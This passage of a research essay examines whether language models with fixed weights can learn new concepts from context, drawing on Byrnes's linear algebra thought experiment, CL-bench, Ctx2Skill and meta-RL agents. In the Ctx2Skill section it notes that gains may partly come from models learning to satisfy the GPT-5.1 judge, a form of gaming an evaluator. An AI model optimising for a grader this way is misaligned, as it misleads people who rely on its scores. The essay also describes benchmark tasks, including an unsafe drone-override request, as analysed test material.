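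He accepted that a fixed network could do a great deal by combining ideas it already had. People can understand a banana hat at first sight, without studying it first, by combining the ideas of a banana and a hat. He compared GPT-3's processing of a prompt to this kind of combination. He thought linear algebra was different because it has too many new concepts that build on one another.

Shah agreed with most of this description but still didn't see why the structured knowledge had to be in weights. His argument is stronger for notes inside the context window than for notes in a separate file. Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a note can affect the output without any decision to look it up. If the window contains a warning that file paths differ between systems, the warning can influence the model as it starts to write a path. That is close to what Byrnes's routines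 do. It works only if the network's fixed weights produce a query and a key that match, which is likely for file paths and much less likely for a concept the network has never used.

A separate file lacks even this, so the model has to infer that a relevant note might exist and then search for it. One reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, seemed to learn a book as well as a person would when he pasted the whole text into the conversation. When the system only made the book searchable, Claude behaved like someone who owned the book but hadn't read it. This is one user's impression, but we would expect it if a file can't prompt the model at the right moment.

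Byrnes also argued that notes are useless to a reader who lacks the concepts in them. He imagined giving a person from 30,000 BC a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and asking for a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The database might include the safe energy for a laser pulse, but the person wouldn't know what a laser was. A critic answered that good textbooks also explain how facts connect. Byrnes would say that the person still needs years of study before the explanations make sense, and that those years change the brain. The disagreement is therefore over whether a model can do the equivalent of that study within a run.

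### A model that has never met linear algebra

In March 2026, in the discussion of his essay on continual learning, Byrnes made the question more precise with a thought experiment. A language model is trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on data from which everything that mentions or depends on linear algebra has been removed. One or more linear algebra textbooks are then put into its context window. Byrnes asked whether the model could answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, and develop the ideas further. He strongly predicted that it could not. He expected the same failure if the window also held the notes Arthur Cayley made in the nineteenth century while inventing the matrix.

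His reason was that the concepts of linear algebra are defined in terms of each other. A typical textbook sentence connects one unfamiliar term to another, so it means nothing to someone who knows neither. A student gets past this because her brain changes as she works. After a few weeks, she can read sentences that were once gibberish and use them to understand others better. Her notes are secondary, since they would save her little of the work if she could send them back to herself before the course.

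Byrnes argued that because a language model's weights don't change, it reads both the textbook and its own notes with fresh eyes on every forward pass. This isn't literally true, because the cache keeps what each layer computed about earlier tokens. His point concerns which layers can use those results. What layer 7 computes at the 12th token can reach layer 8 at the 72nd token, but not layer 4. The early layers therefore always start from barely processed input, and the deepest layers' results are available only to the few layers after them.

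The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps a pass can contain. If working out a new concept took ten layers once the concepts in its definition were available, an 80-layer model could get through a chain of eight new concepts. A longer textbook would let it work on more concepts in parallel, but would not lengthen the chain. If eigenvectors depended on matrix multiplication, matrix multiplication on matrices, and so on for a dozen steps, the model would run out of layers before it got to eigenvectors.

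Another participant described the same limit in terms of gradient descent. In one pass, a transformer can take at most a number of gradient steps proportional to its number of layers, however long its context is. In the constructions by von Oswald and colleagues, for example, each layer performs one step. Byrnes accepted that in-context learning could imitate a few updates this way. He thought future language models might match a minute of human thought, since people can't build much new understanding in a minute either, but he denied that the models could match years of human thought.

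### What written reasoning passes back

A commenter agreed that a single pass has this limit but pointed out that a model can write down something it has worked out about matrices in its late layers, and its early layers can then process that text on later passes. Over 1,000 tokens of reasoning, an 80-layer model can do up to 80,000 layers of work in sequence. The commenter also saw no deep difference between updating weights and adding to the cache, because both change how the network processes the next token.

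Each token carries at most 17 bits back to the early layers, while its cache entries take up 328 kilobytes. Another commenter noted that the network has to turn a rich internal state into a word from a fixed vocabulary and then rebuild the meaning from the bottom layer up. The commenter who had proposed writing agreed but thought that models might manage anyway.

Byrnes didn't think that having the model write out its reasoning changed the situation. The reasoning is more text in the same window, so he regarded it and the textbook together as one longer textbook. Any good textbook already explains that a matrix represents a linear transformation. If no text could make eigenvectors clear within one pass to a model that hadn't been trained on linear algebra, the model couldn't write such a text for itself either.

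Much depends on whether reading a conclusion takes fewer steps than reaching it. It clearly does for calculations, since a model that has written that 37 × 48 is 1,776 can use the number without multiplying again. Byrnes agreed that a language model could in principle carry out any computation by following written steps. But he compared this to simulating a simple computer without understanding the program, and he didn't count it as learning the subject.

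Concepts are harder to judge, but some can also be shortened. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) maps the arrow (1, 1) to (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. An arrow that a matrix stretches without turning is an eigenvector of that matrix. A model with knowledge of ordinary geometry could learn the concept from this definition, without a chapter on determinants. It could even work out facts that the definition doesn't state, such as that a quarter turn of the plane has no eigenvectors among ordinary arrows, because it turns every arrow.

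So the order of chapters in a textbook can make the chain of prerequisites look longer than it is, and Byrnes's claim that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass seems too strong. The claim is more plausible for results that need several new concepts together. In the example, the arrow (1, −1) is also an eigenvector, at right angles to (1, 1). But a picture of arrows on paper isn't enough to prove that every symmetric matrix of real numbers, in any number of dimensions, has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. For that, a reader has to keep many of the subject's ideas in mind at once.

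The commenter thought current models were bad at this kind of learning, would fail the linear algebra test, and might not acquire the machinery for it from ordinary pretraining. Reinforcement learning could reward such learning, but inefficiently. A model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several versions, detect when one had not helped, and look for a better one. The commenter conceded that this could be messy and very slow, but said the same of how humans developed linear algebra. After the exchange, the commenter still found it plausible that a clear enough text existed for some model in the near future, but was a little less confident of it. Byrnes also believed that a closed system of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, but he treated that as a separate question from his argument here, which applied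 only to fixed weights.

They also differed over how much new learning is necessary. The commenter suspected that AI systems could automate AI research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra during a run, because the field's existing concepts still allow many easy improvements. So even if Byrnes is right about the thought experiment, a model with broad knowledge might do a lot of original work by combining ideas already in its weights.

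One participant imagined a network design that avoids the narrow route through text by letting the first layer read the final layer's activations from the previous token. Reasoning could then continue for as long as the run lasted, without each result having to become a word. The participant thought this could work even if new concepts were meaningless to the first layer's weights, because the weights would only need to contain a rule for learning and the understanding would happen in the activations. Byrnes accepted that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate a system that changes a billion weights. But he was convinced that training would not find such a network, and that it would be many orders of magnitude too slow.

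Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, but he thought other observations fitted his prediction. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, people doing very unusual work reported that models fell back on familiar concepts, and models had trouble with private codebases full of unfamiliar, connected parts. These observations have other possible explanations. Companies would want more data even if their models learned well from context, because looking up knowledge in the weights takes no extra work. And a model may fail in an unfamiliar codebase because the relevant file was never in its context.

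### Models trained on old text

The closest thing to the missing experiment comes from language models trained only on text from before a certain date. Levine and colleagues trained a model called talkie, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Digital computers and programming languages came later, so Python should be new to it. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on modern web text, which includes code. For each problem in a standard programming test, they showed the models several randomly chosen Python functions and asked them to write a new one. They allowed 100 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

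The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues took this as evidence that the model understood inverse functions.

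That may be right, but the evidence is weak. In 100 attempts, a model that mostly copies the example with small changes has a fair chance of trying a minus sign. Ciphers that shift the alphabet are also ancient, so talkie's training data may have described them, and it may only have had to recognise the idea in a new notation. Even on a generous reading, it applied one new piece of notation to an old idea, which is much less than building a new concept on other new concepts.

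The failures are just as hard to interpret. The models saw examples of Python but no textbook that explained it, and a textbook wouldn't have fit in a single run. A model card for one version of talkie, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, so a 128,000-token textbook would need more than 60 windows. Poor source material also held the models back. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that training on old texts transcribed by conventional software gave 30% of the performance per unit of computing achieved with human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

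Luo and colleagues trained a somewhat smaller model, TypewriterLM, on text up to 1913. It can take in 8,192 tokens, four times as many as talkie. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions that mostly offer four answers, it got 27.9% right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Talkie got 35.6%, and a modern model with only 4 billion weights got 51.6%. If TypewriterLM failed to learn linear algebra from a book, we wouldn't know whether the concepts were too new or the model was too weak to learn much from any book.

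Physics offers a test because so much of it changed after 1900. A developer has trained a model, GPT-1900, on text from before that year. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model then learned through reinforcement learning to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This training changed the model's weights, so its success doesn't show what a model with fixed weights could work out from its input. Its context is also short. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for an earlier stage of a related version, gives a limit of 2,048 tokens.

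A cutoff date is also an unreliable way to limit what a model learns. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War because modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated documents had slipped into its training data. Training data can also thin out before the cutoff. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), researchers trained a classical Chinese model on text up to 1840 and measured how well it predicted later histories, year by year. Its predictions worsened gradually, and the decline began before 1840 because the court chronicles that made up most of the material for the last dynasty stopped in 1820. Dates are also a crude way to remove a particular concept. A model with a 1930 cutoff can't be used for Byrnes's experiment, because mathematicians had been writing about matrices for decades by then.

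Research published after a model's training data ends provides a weaker test for capable modern models. *InquiTree* (2026) tests research agents on papers from before and after their training cutoffs and reports that they do worse on the newer ones. Part of this gap may arise because the models had already seen the older papers' results. A new paper also usually relies on concepts that its field has used for years, so an agent that did well on it might only be combining familiar ideas.

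A better experiment would compare two capable models of the same design. Researchers would train one without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, and the other without an equal amount of other technical material. The filtering would be difficult, since statistics, quantum mechanics and computer graphics all use linear algebra. Both models would then get the same linear algebra textbook and answer questions that each needed two, five or ten of its concepts at once, with and without room to write out their reasoning. If Byrnes is right, the model trained without linear algebra will fall further behind as the number of concepts grows, and writing won't help it catch up. If written reasoning can pass new concepts back to the early layers, the gap should shrink when the model has room to write, especially if earlier training rewarded it for explaining things to itself.

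## Tests of learning new material from text

Nobody has run Byrnes's linear algebra experiment, but since 2023 researchers have built more modest tests of the same ability. They put unfamiliar material into a model's context window and, without changing its weights, ask questions that depend on that material. The results are mixed, and readers can easily overestimate or underestimate models' ability from them.

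### What a fair test has to rule out

The material has to be new to the model, which in practice means invented, very obscure or very recent. The questions must also be hard to answer from general knowledge. If the contract law of a fictional country closely resembles English law, a model can often answer correctly from English law without using the text. The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the material and see how far the score falls. Removing only part of the material can show which part the model was using.

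A formal proof that a model learns from its input doesn't remove the need for these checks, because a model can meet a mathematical definition of learning by picking out something it could already do. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed, like Xie and colleagues, that a model's training data mix many latent tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, such a model can learn those tasks efficiently from examples in its input, even when the input looks very unlike the training data. In their analysis, the examples mostly identify the task and do little to teach it.

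Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. The model may have overlooked the relevant passage, read it without forming the concept it describes, or formed the concept and then failed to apply it. Better handling of long inputs would fix the first problem. A failure to form the concept would be much more serious for the textbook case, because Byrnes predicts that a model with fixed weights will fail in this way.

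### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Tanzer and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave language models a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. They rated the models' translations with chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shares with a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

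Models in 2023 could take in only parts of the book at a time. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in all of it, and Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person who had studied the same content. This looked very much like the textbook case, since the model had used a whole book on a new subject without further training.

A grammar book contains both explanations of the language and example sentences with translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested these separately and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. A conventional translation model trained further on the sentence pairs performed about as well as a language model given the grammar book. The explanations also contributed little for Nepali and Guarani,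 which the models had already seen in training.

The Kalamang result is good evidence that a model can learn from paired sentences, but weak evidence that it can learn from an explanation. The models may still have understood the explanations, because chrF gives a lot of credit for the right words in the wrong order and is therefore a poor test of grammar. Grammatical information was more useful when Aycock and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, or to label the parts of words with their meanings and functions. Perhaps the models formed some of the grammatical concepts, but the translation scores barely reflected this.

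Kalamang is also new only in a limited sense. Its words and endings are unfamiliar, but a language model has already learned what verbs and suffixes are, and the sentences describe a familiar world. A perfect score would not have answered Byrnes's question about concepts that depend on other new concepts. The models in these studies are now old, and the reanalysis mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama model.

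### Invented laws and drone manuals

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built a much broader test called CL-bench. It has 1,899 tasks and 500 contexts, which are bodies of material for the model to learn from. Experts invented some of the material, including a legal system for a fictional country and a new programming language. For other contexts, they altered real documents or chose obscure and recent ones. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work on average.

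The experts wrote 31,607 rubrics for marking the answers, each a yes-or-no question about what an answer should contain. A language model, GPT-5.1, checks each answer against the rubrics for its task, and the task counts as solved only if the answer passes all of them.

One context is the manual for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. The model has to turn operators' requests into code, using only functions documented in the manual, and it must refuse unsafe requests and offer a compliant alternative. In one request, an operator wants drone D-998 to deliver hazardous material urgently to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands that the model use `force_launch_override()` to skip the safety checks. The manual doesn't contain that function, but it does contain `Safety_request_airspace()`, which is mandatory for a legal flight.

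Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the invented override, but its alternative left out the airspace request and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response passed two of the four rubrics, so the task counted as unsolved.

The model failed mainly at applying the information it had. It had checked the manual well enough to notice that the override didn't exist, and the number and destination were in the request. The task also didn't require a difficult new concept, since calling a required function before a launch is ordinary programming.

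Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all with extended reasoning. The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%.

| Type of context | What the model has to do | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Give advice or judge cases in an unfamiliar field | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| Rule systems | Apply the rules of a new game, language or formal system | 23.7% | 19.0% |
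| Procedures | Carry out instructions from a manual or workflow | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| Data and simulations | Find a pattern in data or reason within a simulated environment | 18.1% | 15.1% |

### How much a score of 23.7% tells us

Requiring a model to pass every rubric in a task lowers scores considerably. An average task has about 17 rubrics. A model that had a 92% chance of passing each one independently would pass all 17 only 24% of the time, and with a 90% chance it would do so 17% of the time. These results happen to match GPT-5.1's score and the average of the ten models, respectively, but we can't infer a model's pass rate per rubric from its score, because real failures cluster, as in the drone task, and the number of rubrics varies between tasks.

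Some rubrics have little to do with learning. In one task, the model gets data on an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and has to find the angle at which the electron entered. GPT-5.2 calculated the angle correctly but failed because it didn't justify the direction it had assumed for the field or state the units of the position data. The physics is also covered in university textbooks, so only the data were new. In Byrnes's terms, the context added information to knowledge that was already in the weights.

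Comparing results with and without the material has a similar weakness. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks when Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, so the tasks clearly depend on them. But a model can fail a task because it lacks a single detail. One rubric requires the production budget of a *Star Wars* film as given by a particular source in the context. A model without that source will probably fail, whether or not the task involves a new concept.

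GPT-5.1's marking is fairly reliable. People checked its verdicts on 100 answers and agreed with more than 90% of them. Verdicts from two other models also matched its verdicts more than 90% of the time, so it doesn't seem to give its own answers higher marks than they deserve. Even so, an error rate of up to 10% would be large compared with the gaps between models' scores. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows what an intelligent newcomer would score after studying the same documents.

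Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and many failed answers had several faults. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the context in 55.3% of its failures, misused the context in 61.5% and broke formatting instructions in 35.3%. Weaker models tended to ignore relevant context more often, and Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest, did so in 66.3% of its failures. The rate of misuse hardly varied, from 60% to 66% across all ten models.

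Ignoring the context is roughly a failure to read, although a model might also process a passage and then not use it. "Misuse" includes cases where the model never formed the concept and cases where it formed the concept but applied it badly, so these figures can't be used to distinguish Byrnes's explanation from a more ordinary one. They do suggest that many failures would remain if only the models' reading improved.

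Most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5–10% of those with contexts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2%. Longer documents may also contain harder material, so length may not be the only cause of the decline. The decline is still a bad sign for learning from the 300-page textbook, because the average input in CL-bench has 10,400 tokens, less than a tenth of the textbook's length.

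The differences within the category of rule systems are more informative about concepts. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical formalisms. Applying a regulation is often mostly a matter of finding the right provision. In a mathematical formalism, definitions build on each other, so these tasks are the part of CL-bench closest to the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes would expect this pattern. But mathematical tasks can be hard even when every concept is familiar, and without a matched set of familiar problems we can't say how much of the difficulty comes from novelty.

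Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below its predecessor, because it lost track of long arguments and broke constraints stated in the context. All ten models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do by late 2026.

### Letting the model study first

In these tests, a model sees the material and the question together and has to answer at once, without first doing exercises as a student would. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ctx2Skill, a system that gives models something like this practice, and evaluates it on CL-bench.

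Ctx2Skill uses several copies of a language model with different instructions. One copy reads the context and writes five practice tasks with rubrics. Another tries to solve them, and a judge marks the answers. Further copies examine the failures, work out what the solver missed and revise a set of notes for it. They also use the solved tasks to revise the task-writer's notes, to help it set harder tasks. This repeats for five rounds without any change to the weights or help from people. The solver then takes the real test with the original context and its notes.

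| Model | Without notes | Notes written in a single pass | Notes from Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

The 25.8% for GPT-5.1 is higher than any score that Dou and colleagues reported. Si and colleagues ran the model at its default reasoning effort, where it scored 21.1% without notes, so the gain was 4.7 points. In the original tests, GPT-5.1 scored 21.2% at low effort and 23.7% at high effort. Letting the model think for longer could therefore have produced more than half of the gain by itself, though the gains from the two methods might also add up.

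If the notes are accurate, they contain nothing that isn't already in the context. So if they help, some of the earlier failures must have come from not finding or not applying the material, and the model was able to do better without new weights. This supports the commenter who told Byrnes that a model might write explanations suited to itself. The support is limited because most CL-bench tasks don't seem to need a long chain of new concepts. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to satisfy the judge. GPT-5.1 marks both the practice tasks and the real ones, using the same kind of rubric, so the notes may teach a model to give the complete, carefully formatted answers that GPT-5.1 accepts.

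More rounds of study soon stopped helping. With GPT-4.1, notes from the first round scored 15.9%, and notes from the fifth scored 14.7%. The practice tasks had become increasingly extreme, and the notes had filled up with advice for unusual cases. To fix this, Si and colleagues kept the hardest failure and the easiest success from each round, tested every version of the notes on them, and chose the best version for each context. This raised the score to 16.5%. The fix is useful, but open-ended learning would require later rounds to build on earlier ones, and here later rounds mostly made the notes worse.

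The notes also helped models that had not written them. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1% with notes by GPT-5.1, about the same as with its own. GPT-4.1's notes raised GPT-5.1 only to 23.1%. A stronger model seems to get information from the material that a weaker one leaves out of its notes.

Si and colleagues also ran Kimi K2.5, a newer model from the same family as one of the original ten, and it scored 19.2% without notes. The published scores therefore changed very little between February and April 2026, but neither paper covers models released after April.

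### A map that the model doesn't use

CL-bench scores only answers, so it can't separate forming a concept from applying it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the models. They used material simple enough to specify exactly what a model had to learn.

The researchers assigned common, unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and took a random walk across it, writing down the word at each step. If one column reads "apple, river, candle, shoe" from top to bottom, "river" can come directly after "apple", but "candle" can't, because it is two squares away. The model's input is only the sequence of words. Park and colleagues had earlier shown that, after a long enough walk, a model's activations for the words come to reflect the layout of the grid.

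One way to measure this is to divide the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words by the sum for all pairs of words. If four words in a row have activations at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, the three neighbouring pairs contribute 1 each and all six pairs total 20, so the ratio is 3/20, or 0.15. If the words were all equally far apart, it would be 3/6, or 0.5. A falling ratio means neighbours are moving closer together relative to other pairs. Lepori and colleagues saw such a pattern in four open-weights models (three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo 2), although in some cases it appeared early and later degraded.

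They then asked whether the models could use the layout. When a model continued the walk, it reliably chose a word next to the current one on the grid. But when the walk was in a user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, it struggled, even though only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer and the activations reflected the grid at least as well as before.

In a harder task, the model saw the walk and then several examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down. In the column above, this rule turns "apple" into "candle". The two words never appear side by side in the walk, so the model needs the layout to work out the answer. The open-weights models did badly. Their best results, around 40%, were on a four-by-four grid. Some passed 75% on that grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so they could often learn the rule itself from the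 examples. Longer walks and worked demonstrations of the whole task didn't help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models had encoded the layout but that it was largely "inert", meaning that the models did not use it to answer. The activations partly support this, since the layout was much more weakly encoded in the words of the examples than in the words of the walk.

The activations could also resemble a map without the network being able to use them as one. The walk puts neighbouring words next to each other, so an attention head that copies a little information from the previous token would pull their activations together. If this explains the resemblance, the failure came earlier, and the concept never formed in a usable way. The distances alone don't rule this out.

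Either way, if the layout takes shape only in the later layers, the result fits the problem with layers from the linear algebra discussion. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making such representations available to earlier layers might help, but they didn't test this.

Models that write out their reasoning have another way to approach the task. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5, and some did much better than the open-weights models when the words lay along a line. On grids, their accuracy fell sharply. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates, which rules out difficulty applying the rule as the cause. They could usually identify that a walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, but the marking was lenient and didn't check whether they could place each word correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid improved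 their results but didn't make them perfect.

These models therefore still have trouble either building a complete layout or using it. The researchers couldn't investigate further because the models' activations aren't public. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse with less written reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with none. The study includes no models from 2026, and newer models might well improve quickly on a task like this 25-word grid.

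### Rules learned from examples alone

In the hidden grid test, models had to discover a structure and then apply a rule. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) kept only the rule and asked whether a model that picks up a rule from examples has learned it in a strict mathematical sense.

The definition comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard theory. A learner sees correctly labelled examples drawn from some distribution P. It has learned the task if, with high probability, its error on new examples stays below a chosen limit. de Wynter requires this to hold even when the new examples come from a different distribution, Q. The definition doesn't restrict where the learner stores what it has learned, so a model with fixed weights and examples in its prompt can qualify, and in that sense the paper's answer is yes.

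De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks used strings of arbitrary symbols wherever possible, to limit how much a model's knowledge of language could help. A random 5% of the labels were wrong, so a model that had learned a task could score at most 95%, and a higher score would have suggested memorised answers.

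| Task | What the model has to do | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Decide whether a string contains "abcabb" | 94% |
| Vending machine, checking | Decide whether a final balance is right | 81% |
| Parity | Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% |
| Maze | Decide whether a series of moves leads to the exit | 63% |
| Vending machine, adding up | Calculate the final balance | 16% |

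The first four are yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, so guessing would give about 50%. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can solve both pattern matching and the maze, yet their scores differ by 31 points. The models also needed many examples, with average accuracy usually peaking at 50 to 100.

Accuracy fell as the test examples differed more from those in the prompt. It fell most steeply with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its steps and had given the best results in four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but isn't robust, because the models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt and don't reliably find the relations that define the task.

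The standard is demanding, because the usual form of PAC learning draws test examples from the same distribution as the training examples. Conventional methods such as decision trees partly share the language models' weakness. When the distribution changed, they also got worse on every task where de Wynter tried them except parity. They beat the language models' average results on about half of those tasks, but they had trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100.

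Reading is unlikely to be the main problem, since accuracy rose steadily as examples were added to the prompts. The fall under changed distributions suggests that the models often learned a rule that was too narrow, because a system that had the rule for parity and applied it correctly would be right about any string. But some of the changes, such as enlarging the maze, also made the problems harder, and a model can learn a rule and still lose track of the steps when applying it. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

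In an experiment with a result similar to the Kalamang one, de Wynter replaced the task description with random words and left the examples unchanged. The models did very badly when they had few examples, but were nearly as accurate as with the real description when they had many. In both studies, the explanation added little when there were many examples. A textbook on a new science usually has far more explanation than worked examples, so its readers have to learn much of the material from the explanation.

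de Wynter left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps by default, and conjectured that they would do better on these tasks but would remain brittle when the distribution changed. The four models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so that conjecture is the part most relevant to current systems, and it is still only a conjecture.

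## Agents that learn an unfamiliar task by acting in it

Unlike a model given a textbook, an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to collect its own evidence by trying things, sometimes accepting a poor result now to learn something it can use later. Reinforcement learning can train a network to do this without further changes to its weights. Researchers have deliberately built such learners since at least 2016, but the early ones had almost no knowledge beyond the small environments they trained in.

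### Rewarding the total over several attempts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent usually starts each attempt at a task with an empty memory, so it can't use what it found out last time. To train an inner learner, engineers let the network keep its memory through several attempts at the same task, and they adjust the weights to raise the total reward from all the attempts. The memory clears only when a new task begins, so the series of attempts is one run.

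A task with two slot machines, known as a two-armed bandit, shows why the total matters. Suppose machine A gives 6 points on every pull. Machine B gives 10 points on every pull in 40% of tasks and nothing in the other 60%. The agent can find out which kind of task it has only by trying B. B gives 4 points on average, so an agent with a single pull should choose A.

With more pulls, the agent can try B once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise go back to A. Over k pulls, this earns an average of

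0.4 × 10k + 0.6 × 6(k − 1) = 7.6k − 3.6

points, compared with 6k from A alone.

| Pulls | A every time | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 18 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 72.4 |

Training that rewarded each pull separately would discourage the first pull of B, which loses 2 points on average. Training on the total from ten pulls encourages it, because the strategy earns 12.4 points more. The trained weights then contain the procedure for testing B, and the activations store the result.

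In 2016, Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks in this way. At each step, the network received its previous action and reward along with the new observation. Duan and colleagues called their method RL² because a slow reinforcement learning algorithm trains a fast one. Hubinger and colleagues considered these systems the closest to mesa-optimisers. The method had little success when rewards were rare and the tasks very diverse, until DeepMind tried it on a much larger scale.

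### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

The Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind described its agent, AdA, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world that it sees in first person. Each task gives AdA a goal and sets rules for how objects change. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so AdA has to experiment to find out which objects to combine and which combinations lead to a dead end.

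XLand allows more than 10^40 tasks. The team built a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 layouts with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and a training run contained one to six attempts at the same task.

AdA's memory is a type of transformer that carries activations forward from earlier parts of the run. The main version had 353 million weights and an effective memory of 1,800 time steps, enough for six of the longest attempts. At each step it received the current image, the goal, any information given about the task's rules, and its own previous action and reward. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt, but it gained most of the transformer's advantage when it could attend to a store of its past activations.

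Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so the team automated the choice of tasks. The better of two methods kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, roughly the gap between the reward AdA got and the reward it could have got. The estimate used only the last attempt in each run, which favoured tasks that AdA still had not mastered after practice. Simple tasks dominated at first and harder ones later, although nobody had specified that order. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a smaller teacher network that had trained on XLand in the same way.

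The researchers then tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On over 80% of them, its final score improved when it had more attempts. It kept improving up to 13 attempts, though it had trained with at most six. Its score on a first attempt matched that of an agent trained only for single attempts, so the ability to learn during a run had not reduced the skill AdA brought to a new task, contrary to what Byrnes's quiz about the biology textbook might suggest.

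People and AdA also played 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few attempts. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are more informative than the absolute scores. AdA failed some tasks that people could solve. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation extremely rare in XLand. People failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because the controls were difficult.

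Thirteen attempts of 40 seconds take less than nine minutes, but AdA needed 100 billion training steps to learn this quickly. That is more than a century of play, even if each step is only one frame at 30 frames per second. AdA had no language and no knowledge of the real world. It knew how objects in XLand move and how pairs of them can transform, but it had to work out which pairs did so in each new task. It adapted better when its training was more varied. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks outperformed agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger of two models gained more from the additional tasks.

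### Imitating a training history

AdA's learning method developed mainly through reward. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) took a more direct approach and trained a transformer to imitate how another algorithm learns. They ran a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its whole history on each, from the first failures to competent play. They then trained the transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the recorded agents improve over time, a transformer given enough of a history should predict slightly better actions than the most recent ones in it. If it acts on its own predictions in a new task, its performance should improve in the same way.

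The simplest environment was the Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid where the agent could see its own position but not the goal. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There were 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. Another environment was a 3D maze with a hidden platform. A deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and updates its weights as it gets new results, generated the histories for the maze.

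The transformer improved during the run in all of these environments while its weights stayed fixed, and it needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated. It needed a context covering two to four attempts to learn well. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to improve.

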